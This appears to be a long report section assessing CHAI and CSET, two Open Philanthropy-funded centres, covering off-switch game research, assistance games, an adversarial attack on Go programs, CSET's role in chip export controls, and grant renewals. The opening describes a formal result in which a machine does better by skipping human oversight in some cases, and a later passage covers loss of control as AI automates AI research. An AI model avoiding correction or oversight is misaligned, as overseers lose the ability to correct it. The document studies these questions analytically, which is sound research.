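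CHAI researchers later found that problems can arise even when the person is rational and the machine is correctly designed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers a machine and a person who know different things. The machine has obtained code to delete some files and can see whether the code suits an old or a new operating system. Only the person knows which system the computer runs.

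| Computer | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the machine always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the machine asks only about new-style code and runs old-style code without asking, since the worst result of running old-style code is a small loss. That is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, so the person is better off when the machine avoids oversight in half the cases.

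Garber and colleagues proved that a machine never loses by waiting if the person knows everything it knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information, or the machine less, sometimes makes the machine wait less often. Garber and colleagues also assumed that asking the person has no downside. Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the original result needs this assumption.

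A machine cannot always learn a person's goal by watching their behavior, even if the person never makes mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyzes cases in which the same action would be best under two different goals. Someone who fills a kettle may want tea or coffee, and a machine that only sees them fill it cannot be sure which. Active teaching was meant to solve this problem, since a person who knows the machine is watching can choose an action that shows which goal they have.

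Carey's objection seems the most damaging, because people most need an off switch when something else has already gone wrong. The off-switch game shows that a well-designed machine could have a reason to accept correction, but not that any machine now in use has one. Still, two of these criticisms came from Berkeley, with Russell as an author of both. That partly answers whether CHAI would publish findings that count against the approach its donor had backed.

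### CHAI's later work

For years, researchers studied assistance games mostly through small examples. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied them to the video game *Minecraft*, where an assistant helps a person build a house without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the person wants. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that plans moves in board games, with a neural network that predicts the person's actions. People who used the assistant needed significantly fewer actions to finish the house.

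The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and can reward answers that only look good. But nine years after assistance games were first formally defined, their most ambitious test was still a building game.

Meanwhile CHAI's research had broadened. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, named five areas: assistance games, recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation among several agents, and the effects of AI on society. Russell included recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or news stories people see, because they are among the largest AI systems in use and already cause preventable harm.

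Comparing the 2016 list with CHAI's later work shows a partial match.

| Topic in 2016 | Closest later work |
|---|---|
| Learning values from several kinds of evidence | Assistance games, reward learning, learning by imitation |
| Goals with partly defined terms | No clear match among the titles in the 2023 report |
| Human inconsistency and limited reasoning | Learning from several teachers with different expertise |
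| Ideal values, tradeoffs among people, stability of values | Changes that recommender systems cause in people's preferences |
| Not on the list | Attacks on Go programs, cooperation, regulation, safety of language models |

The work on recommender systems is closer to the founding topics than it looks. A system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing what people want, so whether values are stable matters in practice. CHAI researchers proposed ways to estimate such changes and to penalize a system for causing them.

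Robustness was a larger departure from the center's founding topics. CHAI researchers used a simple trick to beat strong Go programs whose objective, winning the game, was clear. The failure lay in what the programs had learned, which the founding topics hardly covered.

The 2023 report lists twelve works under Russell's own name. Going by their titles, only three clearly concern learning what people want or protecting their preferences, the subject for which CHAI is best known. Others deal with learning from recorded data, probabilistic programs, teamwork and the case for banning AI weapons. Russell's publications are not the same as the center's program, and some of the technical papers may serve its aims indirectly.

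The public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed CHAI further toward work on regulation. Russell called the release an opportunity to pay more attention to new rules, and in the following months he met or addressed officials in at least seven countries. CHAI had already begun moving in this direction in April and May 2022, when it hired a full-time scientist to work on recommender systems and a full-time policy fellow.

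Language models also changed the technical problem. In 2016 it was natural to ask how designers could give a machine the right objective. By 2023 companies were training very large networks whose workings nobody understood, and Russell argued that it was not enough for such a system to seem to work. CHAI wanted systems that people could prove safe, so it took up topics such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program.

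By 2025 CHAI had begun to apply the older idea to the newer systems. The Longterm Wiki, an outside reference site, summarizes a copy of CHAI's news page from March 2026. The page featured research on when a machine should act alone and when it should yield control to an expert, a more practical form of the off-switch question. It also described work on making language models less likely to flatter their users and on what political neutrality would mean for an AI system.

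The call for posters in CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists fifteen subjects, from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to AI ethics. Assistance games share one line with human-AI collaboration. The workshop invited about 250 people from across the field, so the list reflects AI safety as a whole more than CHAI's own work. The workshop does serve one purpose of the founding grant, since Open Philanthropy wanted a place where researchers could learn about AI safety and help the field grow.

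CHAI's research topics have therefore changed a good deal since its founding, but its purpose has changed little. The founding topics reflected how Russell and his colleagues saw AI safety in 2016, and the field has since expanded to include others.

### CSET and the technology race

The comparison is harder for CSET because the donor's worry and the center's program seem to diverge. Open Philanthropy shared Danzig's worry that officials care too much about technological superiority. It feared arms races and a "use it or lose it" first strike, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits.

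On April 30, 2025, CSET held its first spring symposium, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". In its announcement of the same title, CSET asked what it would take to win "the global technology race" and promised advice from former officials, industry leaders and its own experts. A reader who knew only Open Philanthropy's case for the grant might see this as the attitude CSET was meant to correct.

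The research is more varied than the title, but competition runs through it. CSET describes the work of seven teams in its report on 2025:

- The applications team examined nearly 3,000 contract awards for AI-related work to see how Chinese companies supply the People's Liberation Army.
- The team on AI and cybersecurity studied how far foreign and open models had caught up with the leading American ones.
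- The biotechnology team advised officials on biological threats and on risky research, and planned recommendations for American leadership in the field.
- The data team updated a tool that shows where China has advanced in making chips, and prepared a dataset on more than 2,000 advanced semiconductors.
- The governance team compared American, European and Chinese approaches to AI, published work on how AI causes harm, and testified about protecting the American lead over China.
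- The workforce team studied the supply of skilled workers in fields that matter to American competitiveness.
- The Peer Watch team, which follows science in China, reported that the country was pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as people, by several routes at once.

All seven summaries mention China, foreign competitors or American leadership. Only the biotechnology and governance summaries clearly describe research on safety or on how a technology causes harm, although the cybersecurity team also wrote about hackers who used AI. CSET has also long been interested in talent. Its *CyberAI*, a page on one line of its research, lists a study of how 550 winners of leading science prizes first came to the United States.

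Counting mentions of a topic can't establish the purpose of the research. A study of Chinese military contracts can help officials win an AI race, but it can also show them that a feared program is smaller than they thought. Some people who worry about AI accidents also favor an American lead, on the grounds that a country far ahead can afford to slow down and test its systems. Others reply that trying to stay ahead makes everyone hurry. It isn't clear from CSET's annual summary which view its researchers hold, and they may well disagree.

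In September 2026, CSET published a report by senior fellow Andrew Lohn with a message much closer to the donor's. Lohn argues that winning the AI race does not by itself guarantee "any economic, social, or military benefit", and that countries and companies need a theory of how AI would lead to victory or profit. Like Danzig, who complained that superiority does not prevent accidents, Lohn tells officials to stop treating a lead as an end in itself.

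### A workshop on AI that builds AI

CSET came closest to the donor's most serious worries in July 2025, when it held a closed workshop on how far AI systems might automate AI research. The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on the discussion.

The report gives two reasons for concern. As AI systems do more of the research, people will understand and supervise less of it. If research speeds up, people will also have less time to notice new dangers and respond. In the most extreme case, each generation of systems quickly builds a better one, until a company has AI far beyond human ability and few people outside know about it. The participants disagreed about how likely this was but broadly agreed that it was possible and deserved preparation.

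Much of the disagreement concerned bottlenecks. If AI made 80 percent of research work a hundred times faster, the whole process would run less than five times faster, because the other 20 percent would take as long as before. People who expect slow progress think some tasks will remain hard to speed up, while those who expect an explosion think faster research will soon remove each obstacle. The report warns that new data may not settle the question, since each side can explain away the other's evidence.

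Toner and colleagues therefore concentrated on measures that would be useful in either case. They suggested that companies disclose more about how they use AI in research, that governments protect employees who report dangerous conduct, and that companies manage the risks of models they use only internally. These measures address accidents and loss of control, and the researchers attributed the danger partly to competition between companies. But they also observed that controls on computing power could let the United States and its allies slow their competitors, so both themes appear even in this report.

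CSET continued to address the subject after the report. Toner listed the security and governance of the most advanced AI as one of CSET's four priorities for 2026. CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) notes that she discussed the automation of AI research with TIME in August.

### Three explanations

CSET may have drifted toward what policymakers ask for. Officials in Washington want to know about China and technology the government can use, and CSET considers their questions when choosing projects. CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, a job advertisement from September 2026, describes research on how the American government, its allies and its competitors can make "effective use" of AI. The role requires someone who can judge the technology against operational needs. The advertisement also mentions past work on human judgment and control over military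 AI, so safety is included, but usefulness to the government comes first. The 2025 symposium, whose keynote speaker was a former under secretary of commerce, also fits this explanation.

The founding document suggests, though, that CSET did not drift from a different starting point. One of the goals that Open Philanthropy recorded in 2019 was to assess technology around the world, particularly in countries of interest to American policymakers. Neither that goal nor the other two, on policy analysis and training, mentions accidents, arms races or the dangers of seeking superiority. CSET also began its research on chips that year, before most officials were asking about them. CSET wrote that the automation of AI research was "largely absent from policy conversations" when it held its workshop, so official demand cannot explain why it chose that topic.

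Another possibility is that CSET deliberately earned credibility first, working on subjects that security officials already respected so that they would listen when it raised stranger ones. Open Philanthropy's worry about provoking regulation too early is consistent with such a plan. So is the order of events, since CSET had an established reputation by the time it brought company researchers and government staff together to discuss loss of control.

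No published document describes such a plan, however, and the order of events has a simpler explanation. A workshop on AI systems that do AI research would have had little to discuss in 2019. By 2025, companies were using their models heavily in their own research, and before the report came out, OpenAI had announced a goal of building an automated researcher by March 2028. Under a plan to build credibility and then use it, the conventional work should also shrink, but three of the four priorities for 2026 continue it.

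The remaining explanation is that the donor mainly wanted officials to have good advice and did not require the center to promote the donor's thesis. Open Philanthropy called "high-quality and well-informed advice to policymakers over the long run" one of the most promising ways to make AI beneficial. It could not foresee which details would matter to the important decisions, so it had reason to pay for capable analysts and leave the topics open. It tied almost none of its money to named projects, and it renewed its support in 2021, when it could already see the center's work. The one project it named was on risky biological research, not on AI accidents.

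This explanation has the most evidence behind it, but it is incomplete. Open Philanthropy also praised the founding team as able to give "safety-conscious" advice, and it hoped for officials who took accidents and emergent risks seriously. It had a thesis of its own, even if it did not write that thesis into the center's goals. Its case for the grant also disputed Washington's view of superiority, which a donor who cared only about the quality of advice would have had no reason to do.

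Most likely, Open Philanthropy paid for broad advice in the hope that well-informed officials would come to share its worry, and CSET's audience then shaped how the center presented its work. That audience thinks in terms of winning, so a center seeking its attention would eventually hold an event about how to win. The center's language changed more than its subject, since foreign technology was part of the program from the beginning.

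Toner may also have contributed to the center's turn toward the most advanced AI in 2025 and 2026. She helped organize the workshop while Murdick was still director, and made the subject a priority after she took over. Because she once worked at Open Philanthropy, the donor's concerns may have persisted at the center through her. She could equally have formed her view from the news, as many people in the field did.

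Some uncertainty remains because neither CSET nor the donor has published the mission stated in their grant agreements. If that mission refers to accidents and arms races, much of CSET's work on competition departs from it. If it refers only to sound analysis for policymakers, CSET's research on chips, talent and Chinese procurement is what the donor paid for.

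## What CHAI and CSET have influenced

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI to help establish AI safety as an academic field, and CSET to improve the advice American policymakers get. Both aims concern people outside the centers, so the centers' research topics cannot show whether either succeeded. Most of the evidence comes from the centers or their funder, all of which have reasons to think well of the results. Journalists, some of them hostile, are the main outside source.

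### Four kinds of evidence

Attention, meaning how often other people cite, report or discuss a center's work, is easy to count but follows the news. In his progress report for the year to April 2023, Russell listed a selection of 37 interviews, articles and broadcasts, only five of them from before December 2022. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Russell had been warning about AI for years, so most of the new interest probably came from ChatGPT and little from anything CHAI had published.

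Citations in official documents seem to be better evidence of influence, depending on who wrote the documents. In 2021 CSET announced that the White House, the National Security Commission on AI, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service had cited its research. Matheny had been a member of the commission, and former CSET staff were working in the White House by then. The Senate committee and the research service had no such obvious tie to CSET's leaders, so their citations are stronger evidence.

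Adoption means that someone with power used the work in making a decision, but a decision can match a recommendation without resulting from it. Owen Daniels, a CSET researcher, told BBC News that parts of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan were promising and in line with what CSET had already recommended, and CSET reprinted the remark in its annual report for 2025. He may be right about the resemblance, but several organizations usually recommend the same popular measure, and an administration that has already made up its mind can cite whichever study supports its decision.

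The careers of staff and students are another clue to a center's influence, since people can carry its ideas with them for decades. By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, had published more than 120 reports, and had former employees at the National Security Council, the White House science office, Congress and Stanford University. But if a center hires people with government experience, many of them will return to government whatever they learn there. Tarun Chhabra, who went from CSET to the Biden White House, had also been a director of strategic planning at the National Security Council and a speechwriter to the secretary of defense, according to his Aspen Security Forum speaker biography, *Tarun Chhabra*.

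Counterfactual influence is the change that would not have happened without the center. Donors want to know this most, and the other three measures are only indirect evidence of it. Nobody can observe it directly, so any estimate depends on what else was happening at the time and on participants' memories. It also comes in degrees. If a center makes a government adopt a policy two years early, it deserves credit or blame only for the policy's effects during those two years.

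### CSET's advice on computer chips

The best-documented case of influence by either center concerns the export controls the US government announced on October 7, 2022. The controls cut China off from the most advanced chips for training AI models and from specialized tools that Chinese factories would need to make such chips.

The part about tools resembles an argument that *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) had made two and a half years earlier. The Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories and might eventually match the best in the world, but only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the machines that such factories use. If all three refused, then for years to come China would have almost no way to build advanced factories or keep them running.

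China would then have to keep buying its best chips from companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. The plan was meant to preserve this dependence because, Khan and Flynn argued, it would let democratic governments block sales to particular buyers or for particular uses, such as advanced weapons and surveillance, while allowing other sales. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a later CSET policy brief, has the same goal of keeping China dependent on imported chips.

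Two of Khan's colleagues wrote about the chips themselves, according to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, which draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. In February 2020, Chhabra co-wrote a report recommending that the United States and its allies agree on terms for exporting leading AI chips to China. That August, Ben Buchanan called computing power a key input to AI and warned that the United States was likely running out of time to limit China's access to it.

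### From the think tank to the White House

Matheny, Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan all went on to work on AI policy in the Biden White House. One former official told WIRED that the group began working to keep advanced chip-making equipment out of China during the presidential transition. Chhabra led the development of export control policy. Khan worked on semiconductors at the National Security Council and advised the secretary of commerce, according to his profile at the Institute for Progress, a think tank where he is now a fellow.

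Matheny himself brought Buchanan in, under the 1970 law that lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and that the government reimbursed the university every month (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Buchanan replied that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

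In the spring of 2022 Alan Estevez, a former Pentagon official, became the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls. Soon afterwards Matheny and Chhabra told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. Matheny left for RAND that summer. In October Estevez's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

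The rule controls advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them, and certain items for making chips. It also expands controls on transactions that would help build supercomputers or manufacture semiconductors. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes one of the rule's aims as keeping American chip-making equipment "for which there is no foreign alternative" away from China. Khan and Flynn had based their argument on the same weakness in China's position.

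The government followed some of CSET's advice, ignored some, and went further than the rest recommended. For comparison, the table includes ITIF, a technology policy think tank that had no part in CSET's work.

| Adviser | Advice in 2020 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and a co-author, CSET | Agree with allies on the terms for selling leading AI chips to China | Cut off the most advanced chips before any agreement with allies |
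| Khan and Flynn | Deny China chip-making equipment, but keep selling it chips under targeted controls | Restricted the equipment, and cut off the most advanced chips too |
| Buchanan, CSET | Recognize that the time for restraining China's access to computing power was short | Restricted that access in October 2022 |
| ITIF | Avoid acting alone, and coordinate controls with other chip-producing countries | Acted alone, then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to join in January 2023 |

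The biggest difference is that Khan and Flynn wanted China to keep buying foreign chips and so stay dependent on them. But China could also use the best chips to train the best AI models, and during 2021 some officials decided that dependence was no longer enough and that the sales should stop. This weakened the plan in one respect, because a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to learn to make them. Experts warned at the time that the controls could encourage a supply chain without American companies.

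### Would the controls have come anyway?

The first Trump administration's actions suggest that the government would have restricted chip technology even without CSET. In 2019 the administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American suppliers. In 2020 it used an obscure provision to restrict chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and it blacklisted SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker. It also worked with the Dutch government to restrict exports of the most advanced chip-making machines, which have been off limits to China since 2019, according to Tech Policy Press. The United States was therefore already denying China some crucial equipment before Khan and Flynn published their paper.

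Other think tanks proposed similar ideas at about the same time. *Countering China's Technonationalism*, published by the Center for a New American Security on April 24, 2020, calls for a new approach to exports of advanced technology and uses semiconductors as its example. ITIF (2020) proposed export controls by a group of like-minded countries that could make chips. The congressional commission on AI also recommended coordinated controls on equipment, but its advice was not independent of CSET because Matheny was a member.

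The government also had its own experts. Thomas Krueger advised the president on export controls, including controls on AI and semiconductors, at the National Security Council from 2020 to 2022, according to his Just Security biography. Chris McGuire, a State Department official who had worked on the commission's final report, also helped develop the policy. Some former officials told WIRED that their main worry had little to do with AI. They pointed to reports that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped China's military develop hypersonic missiles.

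The case for CSET's influence rests more on how broad the controls were. The Trump administration had mostly targeted individual companies, while the 2022 rule restricted a whole country's access to the best chips. WIRED reports that the White House wanted to cover more items and the Commerce Department preferred a more tailored rule. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand." Without Chhabra and his colleagues, the Commerce Department would probably have written a narrower rule, or a later one. Several former officials credited Chhabra's skill and determination in particular.

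That is evidence about four people more than about CSET. Matheny had run IARPA and Chhabra had worked at the National Security Council, and a new administration might well have hired both even if CSET had never existed. But CSET gave them time to study the subject together before they had to act on it, and its researchers had already worked out which chip-making machines mattered and who made them. Khan's career is the best argument for CSET itself. He chose to study chip-making equipment there, had years to do it, and took what he learned to the White House.

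CSET seems to have made the controls earlier and broader, but it did not create the policy. This conclusion depends on what insiders remember, and officials who helped write an important policy have reasons to describe their ideas as decisive. Estevez, the most prominent named witness in WIRED's account, joined CSET's advisory board in October 2025. Three weeks after announcing the controls, he discussed them publicly at a different think tank, CNAS (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022).

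It is also debatable whether Open Philanthropy, which worried about an arms race, would have wanted this kind of influence. It had funded CSET partly because it feared that officials thought too much about staying ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". CSET's founding director and three of its researchers helped put that policy into practice, though some of them feared China and also dangerous AI, including systems that could design better systems.

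### What the controls achieved

Khan and Flynn's plan depended on three countries refusing to sell, but the countries have only partly refused. Tech Policy Press reports that Dutch sales to China of advanced lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips, doubled from 2022, the year of the American rule, to 2023 and doubled again in 2024. Most Chinese factories could still legally buy machines one step below the best, and Dutch and Japanese companies kept servicing the machines already installed there.

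CSET's researchers have pointed to both the effects and the limits of controls on chip technology. Hanna Dohmen told CNBC in November 2025 that China "still lags significantly" in making chips because of American and allied controls on equipment. Her CSET staff page also lists "The Limits of the China Chip Ban", a 2024 Foreign Affairs article she wrote with two others.

Officials have also had to keep fixing the policy. Nvidia designed a chip for China that came up to the legal limit, and the Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024. In 2025 Trump restricted another Nvidia chip, the H20, and then said he would allow sales in return for a share of the revenue. The Washington Examiner reports that his administration rescinded "the rule" on chip exports, but WIRED found most of the Biden-era controls still in place that year, so the report cannot refer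 to all of them.

By mid-2026, *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) described a "tech policy reversal". Bresnick, a CSET researcher, attributed the change to Washington's fear of losing access to Chinese rare earths, metals that many technologies require. In November the administration moved back toward restriction with a rule against giving Chinese users remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). These changes make it uncertain how much of the 2022 policy, and so of any influence CSET had on it, will remain in a few years. CSET may also deserve some credit for the November rule, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the official who pushed for it.

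### The study of Chinese military contracts

CSET's most visible recent project got attention quickly, but its effects are hard to see. In September 2025 its researchers published an analysis of nearly 3,000 contracts that the Chinese military had awarded for AI-related goods and services. Using the military's own procurement documents, they found that newer vendors were winning work alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. Two of the researchers concluded in Foreign Policy that cooperation between China's military and its civilian industry was no longer an aspiration but "a reality".

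The Wall Street Journal covered the study in an exclusive. In October, CSET held a conference centered on it, with John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, as keynote speaker. CSET says in its annual report that the study "informed congressional oversight efforts" on exports of advanced chips.

The newspaper story and the conference show that the study got attention. The last claim is about adoption, but it is vague because CSET does not name a hearing, letter or bill that used the study. A committee already investigating chip exports would also have had plenty of other reasons to continue. Khan had been a senior adviser to the same House committee, so it had ties to CSET before the study came out. Still, the data were new, which makes the study more likely to have had real influence than another opinion about China. If the committee or the Commerce Department acted against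 a company that CSET had identified first, the link would be much easier to prove.

CSET also credits its biotechnology team's briefings with "directly informing" executive branch policy and the final recommendations of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The team briefed the commission, congressional staff and security agencies. An outsider would again want to know which recommendation changed.

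### What the critics claim

CSET's critics also say it has a large influence, but they consider that influence harmful. Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress, describes CSET as one of several policy groups that Open Philanthropy was using to shift the AI debate toward distant dangers. Murdick had testified to Congress about long-term risks from AI, alongside a RAND researcher. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the network to one that former Google executive Eric Schmidt had built, with people "in various places with appropriate funding".

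Tessa Baker of CSET told Politico that the center had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized present harms. Her first point addresses CSET's independence, but the critics also predicted that senators would license the developers of advanced AI, protect the leading companies and neglect everyday problems such as bias and misinformation. Politico showed that the network had access to senators' offices, but not that CSET had changed any senator's position.

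A center that wants its grant renewed may be tempted to exaggerate its influence, and so may a reporter with a story about a hidden network. Agreement between supporters and critics that CSET matters is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The Washington Examiner, though itself a critic, noted that ties between officials and CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated the officials' opinions.

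### CHAI's experiment with Go

CHAI has mostly influenced other researchers, and the experiment it publicizes most concerns the board game Go. Computer programs have played Go better than any human for years. The best ones use deep learning, so nobody can tell from the program why it chooses a particular move.

CHAI's researchers and their collaborators wanted to know whether a superhuman Go program could still be easy to beat. They used an adversarial policy, a player trained to defeat one particular opponent instead of to play well in general. Strong Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, so both sides improve together. An adversary's opponent does not learn from the games, so the adversary can look for positions that the opponent misjudges and steer toward them repeatedly, even if its moves would look foolish to anyone else.

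The adversary beat the Go programs with an approach that Russell described as a "silly strategy" no human would fall for. He used the result to argue that these programs do not understand Go in the way people do. The paper appeared in 2023 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

The experiment is a clear counterexample to the natural belief that a program which beats every champion must be reliable. This matters for AI safety because companies also judge other systems by their average performance, and a system can do extremely well on ordinary cases and still fail badly when someone searches for its weaknesses. Go programs learn from a narrow kind of experience, so other strong systems may not have a weakness this simple, but the burden of proof is now on anyone who thinks a particular system has none.

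CHAI's share of the credit is harder to judge. The paper has eleven authors. Two of them, Adam Gleave and Michael Dennis, finished their doctorates at CHAI that year, and Russell was the last author. Many researchers were already studying how to fool neural networks, and someone else might have tried the same thing with a Go program. CHAI's main contribution may have been to bring together people who expected a superhuman program to have such a flaw and thought it worth looking for.

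### Papers and graduates

CHAI's count of 32 student papers between May 2022 and April 2023 is hard to check. Russell's report lists eleven titles under the graduate students' own heading, two of them working papers, so the larger figure must include student work that appears elsewhere or does not appear at all. His own list includes the Go paper twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. None of this is improper, but a count of papers depends heavily on who does the counting. It also doesn't measure whether anyone used the papers.

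Open Philanthropy wanted more people to work on AI safety, so graduates are closer to what it was paying for. Of the four students who finished their doctorates that year, Gleave went to FAR.AI, Dennis to DeepMind, Paria Rashidinejad to a postdoctoral post at the Berkeley AI lab, and Andrea Bajcsy to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon.

If four graduates a year is typical, Open Philanthropy's renewal of about $2.4 million a year comes to roughly $600,000 per graduate. That overstates the cost of a graduate because the grant also helped pay for postdocs, other students' research and staff, though it leaves out the professors' salaries, which Berkeley pays.

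The four would very likely have earned doctorates and found good jobs without CHAI, because Berkeley's computer science program is among the most competitive in the world, but CHAI could have changed what they worked on. The clearest sign that it did is Gleave's choice to help start a safety organization, though he may have come to CHAI because he already cared about safety. A job at DeepMind is harder to interpret, since the company employs people who make AI safer and many more who make it more capable. A professor such as Bajcsy could have more influence than the others by training students, but that would take a decade to show.

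### CHAI and the law

CHAI makes its boldest policy claim in the same progress report, where it says Russell's involvement was "instrumental" in getting the European Union to treat recommender systems as "high-risk" in its AI Act, which sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI. The claim would be important if true, because high-risk systems face the strictest requirements of any the law permits, and recommender systems choose what hundreds of millions of people see every day.

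The claim is CHAI's own, and it can only concern a draft of the Act. The report covers the year to April 2023, when Russell was holding calls with members of the European Parliament and Commission negotiators. He may have helped to put recommender systems on a draft list of high-risk uses, but the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 does not name them among those uses. Establishing how much he contributed to the draft would require records of the negotiations or testimony from the legislators he spoke to.

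Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, joined Berkeley's CITRIS Policy Lab, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other scholars in a brief to the US Supreme Court. The case concerned Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to CHAI, the brief came up in oral argument, which is notable because the justices had many briefs to choose from.

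CHAI went further and wrote that the Court "ultimately agreed" that making platforms liable for their users' speech was the wrong way to regulate AI in the media. In the brief, Stray and his co-authors had made a slightly different argument, that a platform's liability should depend on whether it had contributed to harm, not on what type of algorithm it used. A ruling in the platforms' favor would not show that the Court had accepted this test.

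Russell also met officials in many countries that year. He attended a meeting on AI at 10 Downing Street in March 2023 and met the staff of three senators, including Chuck Schumer's, on a single day in April. He became co-chair of an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an association of mostly wealthy democracies. But most of the meetings took place after ChatGPT's release, when officials were looking for any computer scientist of his standing who could explain the risks. He had that standing before CHAI existed.

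### The forecast for CHAI

In a forecast published with the founding grant, Open Philanthropy estimated a 50 percent chance that two years later CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. Open Philanthropy recorded forecasts like this so that it could later check how accurate the predictions behind its grants had been.

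The usual way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² both equal 0.25. Open Philanthropy's 50 percent forecast about CHAI would therefore get the same score whatever happened by August 2018, so that score is not evidence of good or bad judgment. Assessing Open Philanthropy's judgment would require a large set of its forecasts, to check whether about half of the events it rated at 50 percent happened.

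The outcome would be more informative than the score, but it would mainly reflect CHAI's size and standing, because CHAI could have met both conditions by spending its money and impressing a single adviser. Open Philanthropy's decision in 2021 to roughly double its yearly support suggests that its staff thought well of the center by then, but this is again the funder's opinion, and it came more than two years after the forecast was due. A forecast about influence would have needed a different question, such as how many of CHAI's first ten graduates would still be working on AI safety five years after leaving Berkeley.

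## Renewal, endowment and exit

Open Philanthropy had to decide what would follow its founding grants, however uncertain it was about what each center had achieved. A founding grant can end in several ways:

- In a renewal, the same donor pays for another term.
- A tie-off grant is a last payment, often larger than usual, that gives the center time to find other support.
- With a matching grant, the donor adds a fixed amount to every dollar that others give.
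- In a handover, other donors take over the founding donor's share of the budget.
- An endowment is invested capital, of which the center spends only a few percent a year.
- In a closure, the center stops work.

Donors can combine these. Ford's last grant to Resources for the Future, for example, depended on the institute securing a large enough endowment.

### The renewals of 2021

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for both centers in 2021, about seven months before CHAI's founding grant ran out and more than two years before CSET's did. Murdick, then CSET's director, called the new money "validation funding" in The Hoya. CSET planned to spend much of it on staff and research.

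Open Philanthropy had little evidence of CSET's influence when it made the grant. The center's best-documented effect on policy, the export controls of October 2022, came fourteen months later. Open Philanthropy must therefore have judged the center mainly on its output, reputation and people.

Early renewal gives a center's staff security, but the funder must decide without the evidence that the rest of the term would have produced. CSET's renewal came with almost half of its five-year term remaining.

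Open Philanthropy also paid for some of CHAI's work outside its grants to Berkeley. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes a grant of $500,000 over two years for the stipends, software and computing of CHAI's interns. The money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that buys services for university research groups, and followed an earlier grant in February 2022. CHAI therefore received somewhat more from Open Philanthropy than the total of its direct grants.

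### After the 2021 money

CHAI's five-year renewal ended in January 2026 if the term began with the award in January 2021, or in August 2026 if it began when the founding grant ended. Good Ventures revised the amount in April 2024 but gave no new end date. CSET expected its money to last through 2025. By early October 2026, both terms had therefore run out, and neither the centers nor Coefficient Giving had announced a replacement grant.

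CSET may have a new grant that has not been announced, but a large one would probably have become public unless CSET and its funder were still negotiating. CSET publicized its 2021 increase with a press release, and other grantees have reported new money quickly. The *Support Us* page of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, already lists $22,732,096 in general support from Coefficient Giving dated October 2026.

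CSET's donor list is also weak evidence of this. A copy from September 2026 still lists Open Philanthropy, ten months after the funder changed its name. A new grant would have given CSET a reason to update the entry, though web pages often go uncorrected.

A grant's money can also outlast its term. If each CSET employee costs $250,000 a year, including data and overhead, and the center averaged 45 employees over seven years, it would have spent about $79 million of the $105 million that Open Philanthropy gave. The remaining $26 million or so would pay for a staff of 50 for another two years, even without other donors. The cost and staff figures are guesses, and CSET has also spent money on research grants to other organizations, but the estimate shows how it could still be hiring in the autumn of 2026 without a renewal.

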